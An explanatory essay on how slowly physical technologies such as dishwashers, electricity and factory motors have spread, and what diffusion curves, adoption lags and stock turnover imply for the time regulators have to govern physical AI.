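# How the slow spread of physical technology affects the time available to govern AI risks

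## Diffusion, regulation and the time between them

Diffusion is the spread of a technology's use through a population, an industry or the world. Economists have measured it since the 1950s, largely because a new machine does little for living standards until many people use it. Their measurements are now relevant to how long governments will have to write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) before it is in wide use.

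Physical AI, which engineers also call embodied AI, acts through a machine such as a robot, a vehicle or a drone. Somebody has to build, buy, install and maintain each machine. A purely digital capability, such as writing software or imitating a voice, reaches new users through computers and networks they already have. Physical AI ought to spread more slowly, then, and give regulators more time to deal with it. Whether it does depends on how fast the machines spread, how fast regulators act, and how many machines it takes to do serious harm.

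### From patent to kitchen

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute arguing that AI is a "normal technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish four things that people conflate in everyday speech. Invention is the development of a new method. Innovation turns the method into a product. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use the product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises.

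The dishwasher went through these stages at very different speeds. The US patent office granted Josephine Cochran (or Cochrane) a patent in late December 1886 for a machine that cleaned dishes with water pressure instead of scrubbers. By 1893 she was showing it at the Chicago World's Fair, and restaurants and hotels were buying it. Most households were not buying it. The machine needed a lot of hot water, and many homes had heaters too small to supply it, according to Lemelson-MIT's *Josephine Cochrane*. Only about 7% of American homes had a dishwasher in 1960, and Works in Progress' *Inventing the dishwasher* puts the share at about 73% in 2020.

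The spread of a technology has both breadth and depth. Breadth of use is the share of possible users who have taken the technology up at all, which economists call the extensive margin. Depth of use, or the intensive margin, is how intensively the owners use what they have. The US government's energy statistics agency, the EIA, found in its survey for 2024 that 99.5 million of 132.5 million American homes, or 75%, had a dishwasher. But 19.2 million of those households reported running it zero times a week, and only 13.7 million, about one in ten of all homes, ran it seven times or more. For many risks depth is the better guide, because a machine such as a delivery robot does no harm while it sits unused.

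Economists also measure the adoption lag, the years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) estimates an average lag of 41 years across 31 technologies and 139 countries. A technology can arrive in a country early and still spread slowly there. The dishwasher went on sale in the United States almost as soon as it was invented, but most American kitchens did not have one for most of a century.

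### The argument and its premises

The case for expecting time to regulate physical AI runs as follows:

1. Technologies that require new machines spread slowly, usually over decades.
2. The harm a technology does grows with its spread.
3. Regulators can notice a harm while few machines are in use, and can get rules obeyed before there are many.
4. Physical AI requires new machines.
5. So physical AI leaves time to regulate.

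Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic and social effects of AI in general, including software, to take decades, because people and organisations need time to change how they work even when a product is free and online. They also think the risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. If they are right about both, the argument hardly needs its fourth premise.

In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Shaoshan Liu (2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion about the machines themselves. Liu grants that capital costs, safety certification and the work of fitting robots into a site may slow diffusion. But once the robots are in place, software updates could improve them faster than the agencies responsible for each sector can adjust. Liu presents this as a possibility and acknowledges that data on the deployment of general-purpose robots are thin. The objection still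 matters because regulators care about the spread of what the machines can do, and the first premise covers only the spread of the machines.

The link between spread and harm is also looser than it looks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given level of diffusion. Seat belts, for example, cut deaths per car without cutting the number of cars. A government with slow rules but good adaptation may therefore tolerate more spread than a count of machines would suggest. However, some harms need only a handful of users, and for those, low adoption doesn't mean low risk.

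### The logistic curve

When economists plot the share of users who have adopted a technology against time, the result is often an S: a slow start, a steep middle and a levelling off. Zvi Griliches fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid corn across the American Midwest in 1957, and the usual formula is the logistic curve:

share = K/(1 + exp(-b(t - t0)))

K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption settles. The midpoint t0 is when adoption reaches half of K, and b sets the speed. Fink and colleagues describe two kinds of explanation for the curve's shape. In one, people learn about a technology from those who already have it, so adoption spreads somewhat like an infection and slows when few non-adopters remain. In the other, potential users differ in size, skills or wealth, and the technology becomes worth having for one group after another.

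A common measure of speed is the time adoption takes to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, K. Adoption reaches 10% of K when the denominator is 10, so the exponential term is 9 and t = t0 - ln(9)/b. It reaches 90% when the exponential term is 1/9, at t = t0 + ln(9)/b. The time between them is 2 ln(9)/b, or about 4.39/b.

The curve is easier to use when written as the ratio of people who have adopted to those who eventually will but have not yet. This ratio grows by a constant percentage each year, rising 81-fold from 1/9 at the 10% mark to 9 at the 90% mark. While few people have adopted, the share of adopters grows almost exponentially, doubling about every 0.69/b years. For a technology that takes 20 years to go from 10% to 90%, this early doubling takes a little over three years.

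The formula is less useful for forecasting because nobody knows K, the eventual ceiling on adoption, while a technology is still spreading. If every American home will eventually have a dishwasher, the figures for 1960 and 2020 imply a 10-to-90% time of about 74 years. If the ceiling is 80% of homes, the same figures imply 56 years. The curve also describes how widely a technology is adopted much better than how intensively it is used. Fink and colleagues cite earlier work by Diego Comin and others, who found that a country's use of a technology does not typically follow a logistic path when intensity of use is included.

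### When a rule is timely

The governance window is the time between the first clear sign of a risk and the point at which exposure to it becomes unacceptable. The response time runs from that same sign until a binding rule is in place and people follow it. A rule is timely if the response time is shorter than the governance window.

People can disagree about both definitions. What counts as unacceptable is a political judgement and cannot be derived from a curve. Liu would count an authority as having responded when it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review or delivers real support to the people affected, but not when it only issues a statement or begins consulting. Response time is a stricter measure than Liu's, because a formal review may run for years before anyone has to behave differently.

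A regulator might see a risk when adoption is at 1% of its ceiling and need five years to get a rule obeyed. At 1%, there is one adopter for every 99 people who will adopt later. This ratio grows 81-fold as adoption goes from 10% to 90%. If that takes 20 years, the ratio grows by the fourth root of 81, or 3, in five years, so adoption is at about 3% when people start obeying the rule. If it takes two years, the ratio grows 59,049-fold in the same five years, and adoption is at 99.8%.

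| Time from 10% to 90% adoption | Adoption when the five-year rule arrives | Time from 1% to 10% adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 1.7% | 21.8 years |
| 20 years | 2.9% | 10.9 years |
| 10 years | 8.3% | 5.5 years |
| 5 years | 45% | 2.7 years |
| 2 years | 99.8% | 1.1 years |

The last column shows the governance window, assuming that exposure becomes unacceptable at 10%. A five-year response is fast enough if the technology takes ten years or more to spread, but at ten years the margin is small, with adoption already at 8% when the rule arrives. If the technology spreads in five years instead, that figure jumps to 45%. Whether the response comes in time depends on the ratio of response time to spread time, so "decades" of diffusion are reassuring only when compared with an estimate of how long regulators take.

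Another advantage of an early rule is that far fewer machines are already in use at 3% adoption than at 45%. A rule that covers only new units changes the installed base (all the units in use at a given time) through stock turnover, the gradual replacement of old units by new ones. More than a quarter of the dishwashers in the EIA survey were at least ten years old, so a standard that had applied to every new dishwasher for the past decade would have missed them.

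For digital capabilities, the counterpart to the governance window is what the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the adaptation buffer, the time between the first demonstration of an AI capability and its wide availability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that governments should use that time to build defences, because a capability that only the most expensive models have at first soon becomes cheap. The release of a comparable open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware, can end the buffer. Toner's buffer ends once people can get the capability, whereas a diffusion curve counts the people who use it. Effects on jobs or productivity depend on use, but availability may be enough for the attacks that worry Toner. She warns that even a well-used buffer could prove too short.

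### Why the sign comes late and the rule comes slowly

The five-year example optimistically assumed that the regulator would see the risk at 1%. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge gave a reason to doubt that regulators usually see risks that early, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. People could control a technology in its early stages, but they know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. Once they can see the consequences, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

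The first half of the dilemma means that the warning sign appears at a higher level of adoption. If the sign for the slow technology, with its 20-year spread, appears at 5% adoption instead of 1%, the window before 10% shrinks from 10.9 years to 3.4, and a rule that takes five years arrives when adoption is already near 14%. Even with slow diffusion, this regulator needed to see the problem sooner. The second half of the dilemma lengthens the response. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that effects become evident only as people build a technology into products, deploy it and scale it up. By then, there are firms and users with an interest in leaving it alone.

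Collingridge proposed remedies for this dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite it tend to neglect most of them. The remedies include keeping several technical options open and preferring technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct. He favoured systems of many small units over a few very large ones that depend on specialised infrastructure. By that standard, a fleet of warehouse robots is probably easier to correct than a power station, if its owner can withdraw the robots one at a time.

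*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) describes what lawyers call the pacing problem, in which law changes more slowly than technology. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, finds two causes. The first is that legislators write statutes as if circumstances will not change. In 1990 the US Congress set graduated duties for states with too much ozone in their air and tied them to the limit then in force, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the duties stopped making sense, and extensive litigation followed. The second cause is that the institutions have slowed down. American agencies must now produce much more analysis before a new rule will survive in court.

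Marchant's evidence that law lags behind technology consists mostly of cases like this one and the opinions of experts in various fields. His evidence that technology advances quickly is more systematic, but nearly all of it concerns invention, such as transistors per chip, the cost of reading DNA and numbers of patents. Only his count of internet hosts measures how far a technology had spread. His evidence therefore doesn't rule out the argument that slow diffusion gives regulators more time to govern physical AI. A regulator of robots has to keep up with the rate at which they enter homes, streets and workplaces, not the rate at which laboratories improve them.

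Marchant also accepts that regulating late is sometimes better than regulating early, because an early rule can lock in an inferior technology. In 2011 he thought it was too early to regulate nanotechnology, because its direction and risks were still so uncertain that people could not agree on how to define it.

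## How long past technologies took to spread

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) that countries adopted new technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. People usually quote this figure for how long past technologies took to spread. It is based on data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries.

That figure is an adoption lag, so it leaves out the spread among a country's people and firms after the technology arrives. Comin and Hobijn had no records of the arrival dates and inferred them from the shape of diffusion curves, so the figure's accuracy depends on that inference.

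### Inferring a lag from the bend in a curve

For past technologies, governments mostly recorded totals, such as tonnage of ships, kilowatt-hours of electricity and numbers of cars, rather than who used each technology. *The CHAT Dataset* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) describes a collection of such totals for about 104 technologies in 161 countries. A total rises when new users appear and also when existing users do more, so it combines the number of users with how much each one uses the technology. Researchers need another source for the year a technology arrived.

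Comin and Hobijn get it from a model in which a technology is a stream of improved versions. When a country has only just started using the technology, each extra version adds a lot to what its producers can do, and use grows fast. Later versions add proportionally less, and growth settles down to a steady trend. A country whose growth is still slowing sharply must therefore have started recently. Leaving out the adjustments for national income, the equation in the 2008 draft of their paper amounts to this:

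log(use) = a + c·t + d·ln(t - T)

T is the year of arrival, and the adoption lag is T minus the year of invention. The constant a differs between countries and captures differences in how intensively they use the technology. Comin and Hobijn estimate c and d from American data and use the same values for every other country. The bend comes entirely from the last term, whose slope is proportional to 1/(t - T). That slope halves between the tenth and twentieth years after arrival, but falls by only a sixth between the fiftieth and sixtieth.

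For steam and motor ships, the method estimates an adoption date, T, of 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Measured from the first American steamboat patent in 1788, the lag was 25 years in the United States and 171 years in Nigeria.

In a bit less than a third of cases, the method implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before anyone invented it. Some of the data were too noisy to show a bend. In some African countries, decolonisation or civil war had distorted the curve, and elsewhere the records started so late that the curve was already almost straight. Comin and Hobijn dropped these cases and averaged the two thirds that gave plausible and precise answers. In the draft, the mean lag was 47 years but the median was 35, because a minority of very long lags pulled the mean up.

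Later work has found similar averages. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found a mean of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Fink and colleagues at WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, found a mean of 41 years for 31 technologies. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Fink and colleagues followed Comin and Mestieri's procedure with minor changes and 25 of their 31 technologies are the same. Only 57% of Fink and colleagues' estimates were usable.

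| Technology | Year of invention used | Countries with usable estimates | Mean adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 73 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 60 | 39 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 86 | 65 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 35 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 21 | 37 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 71 | 14 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 63 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 43 | 6 |
| 4G networks | 2009 | 32 | 2 |

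Newer technologies generally reach countries sooner after they are invented. In Comin and Hobijn's draft, this lag was on average 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later, and the trend was almost the same before and after 1950. Fink and colleagues estimate that for each year later a technology is invented, the lag shrinks by 0.68% in rich countries, which halves it about once a century, and by 1.22% in developing ones.

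The direction of the trend is much better established than any forecast from it, including a forecast for robots. Extending the rich-country line gives a lag of about ten years for something invented in 2020. But the lines for rich and developing countries cross at around 1980, and after that they imply that developing countries get new technologies before rich ones do, which the data on mobile networks contradict.

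A technology can reach nearly every country and still be used little in most of them. Comin and Mestieri found that the gap in arrival dates between Western countries and the rest narrowed over two centuries, while the gap in intensity of use widened. On average, non-Western countries used a technology about 47% as intensively as Western ones.

### American homes

The share of American households that own various appliances is the most familiar evidence of how long a technology takes to spread once it has arrived. No single source gives clean figures for the whole century, so the dates below combine several. Where ownership crossed a threshold between two surveys, the date is an interpolation.

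| Technology | 10% of homes | 50% of homes | 80% of homes | Years, 10% to 50% | Years, 10% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | about 1909 | by 1925 | about 1940 | 16 | 31 |
| Refrigerator | after 1930 | about 1942 | about 1950 | under 12 | under 20 |
| Washing machine | after 1930 | before 1953 | disputed | under 23 | disputed |
| Dishwasher | about 1964 | 1997 | not by 2024 | 33 | over 60 |
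| Television | about 1949 | about 1953 | mid-1950s (projected) | 4 | about 6 |
| Microwave oven | about 1978 | about 1986 | about 1990 | 8 | 12 |

Electricity was in 8% of homes in 1907 and over half of them in 1925, according to Gizmodo's *We're Still Waiting On The Dishwasher Utopia*. Econlife's *Technology and the gender gap* (2014) reports that 35% of families had electric lighting in 1920. According to *Living Standards in U.S.*, a newspaper report of Census Bureau figures, 79% of homes had electric lighting in 1940 and 94% had it in 1950. Over the same decade, mechanical refrigerators went from four homes in ten to eight in ten. They had been in only 1% of homes in 1920 and, according to MacSurfer's *The 100-Year March of Technology in 1 Graph*, were still in fewer than 10% in 1930.

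The best-measured appliance is the microwave oven, because the US government surveyed it repeatedly while it was spreading. The EIA's *Appliances in U.S. Households, Selected Years, 1980-2001* reports microwaves in 14% of homes in 1980, 34% in 1984, 61% in 1987 and 79% in 1990. Growth then slowed more than a symmetrical logistic curve would predict. A curve that rose from 10% to 50% in eight years should have reached 90% around 1994, but the share was still only 86% in 2001. It had passed 90% by 2024, when the EIA's survey found that only about 6 million of 132.5 million homes did not use a microwave.

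The early rise in adoption matters more to a regulator than the slow tail, and its speed varies widely between appliances. Gizmodo reports that television went from 5% to 50% of homes in five years, while the dishwasher took nearly forty to go from 4% to over 50%. The regulator in the earlier example spots a problem at 1% adoption and needs five years to get a rule obeyed. By then, about 16% of homes would have the machine if it spread as fast as television, compared with 1.5% if it spread at the dishwasher's pace.

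Knowing that a technology is a physical product narrows the range of likely speeds very little, because even mains-powered appliances that households buy in shops have spread at different speeds. Bowden and Offer, in *Household Appliances and the Use of Time*, found that in the United States and Britain appliances for housework spread more slowly than those for entertainment. The microwave is an exception. *Regarding the graph of technological adoption* (2008), a blog post about a New York Times chart, lists the five technologies that reached 80% of American homes fastest. The microwave comes second, behind radio and ahead of the video recorder, colour television and the mobile phone, though the designer who made the ranking called it "guesstimate-y".

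Even the better series disagree about refrigerators. Gizmodo reports that 83% of homes had one in 1971, barely above the Census figure for 1950. But a table that pauluk (2004) copied from an old book onto an electricians' forum gives 89% for 1953 and 99.8% for 1971. A forum post is poor evidence, but the higher numbers are easier to believe because the EIA found that fewer than 0.5% of homes lacked a refrigerator in 1980.

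Sources disagree even more about the washing machine. The book's table has it in 92% of homes in 1971, while Gizmodo gives 71%, and the EIA's surveys show a rise from 74% in 1980 to 79% in 2001. The book's table and the EIA's surveys therefore differ by at least 30 years on when washing machines reached 80% of homes.

Many popular charts of American adoption probably inherit these problems. Our World in Data's *Share of United States households using specific technologies* (2017) combines more than a dozen sources, including the New York Times chart. The dataset's definitions list two separate series for refrigerators and two for washing machines. Some lines show shares of households, others show shares of adults, and the lines for power steering and disc brakes show shares of cars produced. Shares of production would mislead anyone thinking about regulation, because a feature can be in every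 new car years before it is in most cars on the road.

The disagreements change some of the table's entries by decades, but they don't remove the contrast between television and the dishwasher. Choosing between the two 1971 figures for dishwashers, 18% and 26.5%, changes the date when dishwashers passed 10% by only a few years.

### Farms and factories

Robots may well reach workplaces before they reach many homes, so the record for industry is probably the closer comparison, though it has less evidence. Griliches's study of hybrid corn measured spread directly, as the share of each area's corn land planted with hybrid seed. This is a good measure because a farmer who tries the seed on a tenth of the farm adds only that tenth to the total. Fink and colleagues note that fitted curves like his can level off at different heights in different places, so two places can have the same share of adopters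 today while adoption is about to surge in one and has nearly finished in the other.

Seed is a poor guide to robots, though, because farmers buy it regularly anyway and, if they like the results, can switch the whole farm over without scrapping a machine. In 1961 Edwin Mansfield used a similar method on twelve major innovations in coal mining, iron and steel, brewing and the railways. Most required firms to buy new equipment, and the savings came only after a significant investment. An owner deciding whether to install a robot faces much the same choice.

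Mansfield measured the share of firms that had adopted an innovation. A railway that had bought one new locomotive counted the same as one that had replaced its whole fleet, so the curve can be close to its ceiling while old machines still do most of the work. Anyone using these curves to forecast the number of robots in factories would have to add the time each firm takes to go from its first robot to its last.

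The cross-country lags suggest that industrial equipment does not spread at any typical speed. Fink and colleagues estimate a lag of 117 years for the spindles used in cotton mills, which they date from 1779, 48 years for steel from electric arc furnaces, dated from 1907, and 14 years for steel from oxygen furnaces, dated from 1950. The lags for the two furnaces differ even though both are large, expensive and useful only in a steelworks.

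Production equipment may spread between countries more slowly than consumer goods. Kenny and Yang, in *Technology and Development*, updated the cross-country data and found that poorer countries had largely caught up in their use of consumer technologies, but had caught up more slowly and only partly in production technologies. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. Neither result shows how fast technology spreads within a single factory sector, which a workplace safety agency would want to know.

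### When the clock starts and stops

Fink and colleagues date both the mobile phone and the electric car to 1973, the year of the first call from a portable phone and the year General Motors showed a prototype urban electric car. This gives a lag of 14 years for the phone and 37 for the car. Both starting dates are defensible, but each could easily have been different. The blog post on the New York Times chart dates the mobile phone from 1983, when people could first buy one, which would shorten the lag to about four years. Manufacturers were already selling electric cars around 1900, and counting from then would lengthen the car's lag to more than a century.

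Synthetic fibre shows how directly the choice of invention date affects the estimated lag. Comin and Mestieri dated its invention to 1931 and found an average lag of 29 years. Fink and colleagues used the same method and much the same data, but dated the invention seven years earlier, to 1924, and found an average lag of 37 years.

The end of the lag can also be artificial. For electric cars, most of the 21 countries have lags within about a year of 37, counted from 1973, although they did not all adopt the cars at the same time. A 37-year lag ends in 2010, the first year of Fink and colleagues' data on electric cars. Tractors and fertiliser have the same problem. About half the countries have an identical tractor lag of 69 years from 1892, and about half have a fertiliser lag of 51 years from 1910. Both lags end in 1961, the year the records begin in the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's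 database, which supplied both series. The 65-year lag for tractors therefore largely reflects when the UN's figures begin, and is not evidence that farm machines spread slowly.

### Three generations of mobile network

Fink and colleagues report in their abstract that adoption lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. But their table includes only two technologies invented after 2000, 3G and 4G, with lags of seven and two years. Fifteen years is closer to the lag for mobile phones and personal computers, which they date to 1973.

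Fink and colleagues also report that lags shrank faster among technologies invented after 1990. The lag fell by 5.7% for each later year of invention, compared with 0.92% for technologies invented before 1990. A similar speedup across new technologies in general would seriously weaken the argument that slow diffusion leaves time to regulate, but the evidence for it is narrow. The only technologies in the data from after 1990 are 2G, 3G and 4G, which are successive generations of one technology. For 2G, only 23 of 110 countries gave usable estimates. The rich-country result rests on 12 observations, and Fink and colleagues advise caution about it.

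The mobile series count everyone a network covers, including people who live within range of a 4G mast but own no phone. The electricity series counts the power that stations generated. Coverage reasonably measures who could use a network, but it greatly overstates adoption as this argument uses the term, because a few firms putting up masts can add millions of people to the count without those people deciding anything.

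Two further features of the data shorten the recent lags. The lag for each network starts at its commercial launch, in Finland in 1991, Japan in 2001 and Norway in 2009. The lag for solar power starts in a laboratory and the lag for electric cars starts at a prototype, so both include years of development that the network lags leave out. The observations also stop in 2023, so they miss any country that takes more than 14 years to adopt a technology from 2009, while late adopters of the cotton spindle have had more than two centuries to appear in the data.

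The acceleration may still be real. Comin and Hobijn found that lags shortened steadily across 15 different technologies, including ships, cars and MRI scanners, and their data ended before 4G existed. But that older trend is gradual, and the sudden break after 1990 may be due in large part to the choice of technologies and starting dates.

### Waterbeds and microwaves

All of these datasets overrepresent successful technologies. Comin and Mestieri chose their 25 technologies from the 104 available because they were major ones with data from both rich and poor countries, which ruled out any invention that never caught on. The average invention therefore spreads less than the average technology in these datasets, and many never spread at all.

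The EIA's appliance table includes a technology that declined after its early spread, the waterbed heater. In 1987, 14% of American homes had one, the same share that had a microwave in 1980. Ten years after reaching 14%, microwaves were in 79% of homes, while waterbed heaters were in only 8%, and that share fell to 5% by 2001. A logistic curve fitted to waterbed ownership in the mid-1980s would have greatly overestimated later ownership.

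This bias is less damaging for regulating robots than for investing in them, because a machine that nobody wants does little harm and needs few rules. But regulators have to choose early. A machine at 14% adoption may be a few years from being nearly universal or close to its peak, and an agency that waits to find out loses much of the time that an early warning would have given it.

### Arrival in the world and spread in one country

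The 45-year average is a poor estimate of the time an American or European regulator will have, because it covers all countries, and most of them are not rich. Only 17 of the 139 countries in Fink and colleagues' data are advanced economies. Comin and Hobijn found that the United States and Britain, which invented most of the period's major technologies, also adopted them much faster than the rest of the world. The countries that build the first capable robots can expect an adoption lag close to zero.

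Electricity, like the dishwasher, had a short lag but then spread slowly. Comin and Hobijn date its invention to 1882, when the first commercial power station opened on Pearl Street in New York, so by their dating it reached the United States in the year it was invented. Twenty-five years later, 8% of American homes had it. It took another 18 years to reach half of them, and in 1950, 6% still had no electric light. Television went through most of the same rise in under a decade, in homes that already had electricity.

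## Why physical technologies spread slowly, and when they do not

Some machines take decades to spread, partly because the infrastructure they need is missing. In 1910, an American family that wanted electric light needed a power company to run a line down the street and an electrician to wire the house. By 1950, a family that wanted a television could usually just buy one and plug it in. The speed of adoption also depends on price, how long people's existing equipment lasts, how much trouble it is to rearrange a home or factory around the new technology, and how long people take to learn that it is useful. These factors slow adoption by different amounts, and some can stop mattering quite suddenly.

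### Two ways to get an S-curve

Economists have two main families of model for the S-curve. In epidemic models, in which people learn about a machine from its users, the rate of adoption is

da/dt = b·a·(1 - a/K)

Here a is the share who have adopted, K is the ceiling, and the solution is the logistic curve. The equation does not include price, so adoption keeps rising even if the machine never gets cheaper. A sales campaign that doubles the number of early users shifts the whole curve earlier by one early doubling time without changing its slope.

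In probit models (also called rank models), everyone already knows about the machine, and each potential user adopts it when its price falls below what it is worth to them. Suppose the machine is worth six times as much to a user at the 90th percentile of this valuation as to one at the 10th. The price must then fall by a factor of six for adoption to rise from 10% to 90%. That takes 17 years if the price falls by 10% a year, and eight years if it falls by 20%.

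Epidemic and probit models differ in how adoption responds to price. In a probit model, adoption stops when the price stops falling, however enthusiastic existing users are, and a sudden price cut makes adoption jump. A regulator extrapolating from past growth would not see that jump coming. In an epidemic model, adoption has no such jumps, and early growth is a reasonable guide to later growth.

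Rivalry between firms complicates both accounts. Fink and colleagues describe some models in which adopting a technology becomes less profitable as competitors adopt it, and others in which firms have a reason to hurry because they gain by adopting early.

### Price and cumulative production

Prices often fall because manufacturers learn by making things. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. The general form of this learning curve is

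cost of the Nth unit = C·N^(-w)

where C is the cost of the first unit and each doubling of N cuts the cost by a fraction 1 - 2^(-w). For a 20% cut, w is about 0.32.

At that rate, halving the cost takes 3.1 doublings of cumulative production, an 8.6-fold increase. A manufacturer that has built 10,000 machines has to reach a total of 86,000 to halve its cost, and about 740,000 to halve it again. The time this takes depends on how fast production grows. The cost halves in about three years if the cumulative total doubles every year, but takes more than twelve years to halve if the total doubles every four.

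Learning curves and thresholds can reinforce each other, since a lower price brings in more buyers, whose orders lower the price further. But this effect is limited. Ignoring replacements, cumulative sales grow ninefold as a product goes from 10% to 90% of its market. At a 20% learning rate, that only about halves the cost, well short of the sixfold fall in the probit example. If users differ that much in how they value a machine, its cost will have to fall for other reasons as well, such as a much larger foreign market or components that another industry has already made cheap.

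### Stock turnover

Suppose machines last exactly 15 years, the number in use is constant, and owners replace a fifteenth of them each year. If every new unit from today on has a certain feature, a third of the machines in use will have it after five years, and 90% will have it after 13.5 years. In practice, machines fail at different ages. If each has the same chance of failing every year and the average life is still 15 years, the share after five years is 1 - exp(-5/15), or 28%, and reaching 90% takes about 35 years because some old units last far longer than average.

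A safety rule that covers only new units takes effect slowly for the same reason. Suppose the new feature turns out to be dangerous, and after five years a regulator requires a safeguard on all new machines. With the fixed 15-year life, a third of the machines in use by then have the feature without the safeguard. That share stays the same for the next ten years, because the machines being retired are those that predate the feature. The last unsafe machine goes out of use in year 20.

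If the machines last 30 years instead, only a sixth of them are unsafe at the peak, but the last unsafe one runs until year 35. In both cases, the total exposure equals five years of use of the entire stock. Slow turnover therefore helps a regulator keep the number of dangerous machines below a limit at any one time, but it doesn't reduce the total harm from a late rule if harm is proportional to machine-years. Even then, the stock may soon exceed that limit, since a feature in every new unit reaches 10% of a stock of 15-year machines in 18 months.

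When the number of machines in use is growing, the machines are newer on average, so a rule that applies only to new machines covers a given share of them sooner. The table shows the share of machines in use that are less than five years old, which is also the share that such a rule would cover five years after taking effect.

| Life of each machine | Constant sales | Sales growing 10% a year | Sales growing 30% a year |
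|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 50% | 62% | 79% |
| 15 years | 33% | 50% | 75% |
| 30 years | 17% | 40% | 73% |

When sales of a robot are growing by 30% a year, its lifespan hardly affects how quickly the rule covers most of the robots in use. Growth shrinks the older robots' share of the total but doesn't remove them. To reach them, a regulator has to order a recall, a retrofit, or a software update where the machine can take one.

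### How factories electrified

The best-known account of a slow industrial transition is economist Paul David's 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer". Computers seemed to be everywhere, yet measured productivity had hardly responded, and David pointed out that electricity had once been just as disappointing. Around 1900, nearly two decades after the Pearl Street power station opened, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories, according to a later commentary, *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

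Much of the engineering detail comes from Devine's earlier paper, *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). In a typical factory of the 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel turned iron shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. The machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, connected to them by leather belts. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were working.

The first factories to electrify mostly kept this arrangement and replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the 1890s, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Other owners moved to "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting.

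Group drive typically saved 20 to 25% of a factory's coal. But fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so the saving came to less than 1% of total cost. Few owners would replace a working steam engine to save so little. Devine found that power companies had more success selling to firms building new premises. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, likewise attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to old plants that still worked too well to be worth replacing.

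The large gains came from "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead where the shafts had been, and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. In 1901 the engineer Francis Crocker reported that output often rose by 20 or 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Yet unit drive needed five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive, and toolmakers had to redesign their products around the motor. Engineers were still recommending group drive for many uses in 1926, and one shoe factory in Maine kept its full-length shafts until 1962.

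By Devine's figures, electric motors made up under 5% of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. The horsepower series in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing* gives nearly the same shares for 1899 and 1909, and about 12% for 1904. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, drawn through Devine's first and last figures, takes about 31 years to go from 10% to 90%.

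Building infrastructure took part of that time. In 1909, 64% of factories' motor capacity ran on electricity they generated themselves. By 1919, 57% ran on electricity bought from utilities, which had large steam turbines and long transmission lines. Small firms that could not have afforded a generator could now use electric motors. Manufacturers also lacked knowledge of the technology. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending them motors and sending engineers to install them free of charge, which addressed both this problem and the price.

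David and Wright date the productivity gains from electrification to the 1920s. For about three decades before then, American manufacturing output had grown by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year on the same measure, and growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups. They don't attribute all of this to electricity. Power had become cheaper, and mass immigration from Europe had ended, which helped push real hourly wages 50 to 70% above their level of a decade earlier. Higher wages gave owners another reason to rebuild their factories.

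Later work disputes the productivity side of this account. In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) used new estimates for 38 sectors to reject the claim that spillovers from electricity drove American productivity growth between 1899 and 1941. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compares manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and finds no general boost from electrification. These results matter much less to regulators than to economists, because the motors were in the factories whether or not they raised national productivity.

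*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) challenges David more directly. It found that electrification brought rapid and lasting gains in output per worker, and that changes in organisation quickly followed. If this is right, factories did not need decades to learn how to use electricity, and the delay came mostly before adoption, while owners waited for cheap power or for old equipment to wear out. Reorganisation would then explain less of the delay than David thought, and the slow replacement of equipment would explain more. The question is hard to settle because the original returns of the manufacturing census no longer exist and data on individual factories are scarce, as *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) explains.

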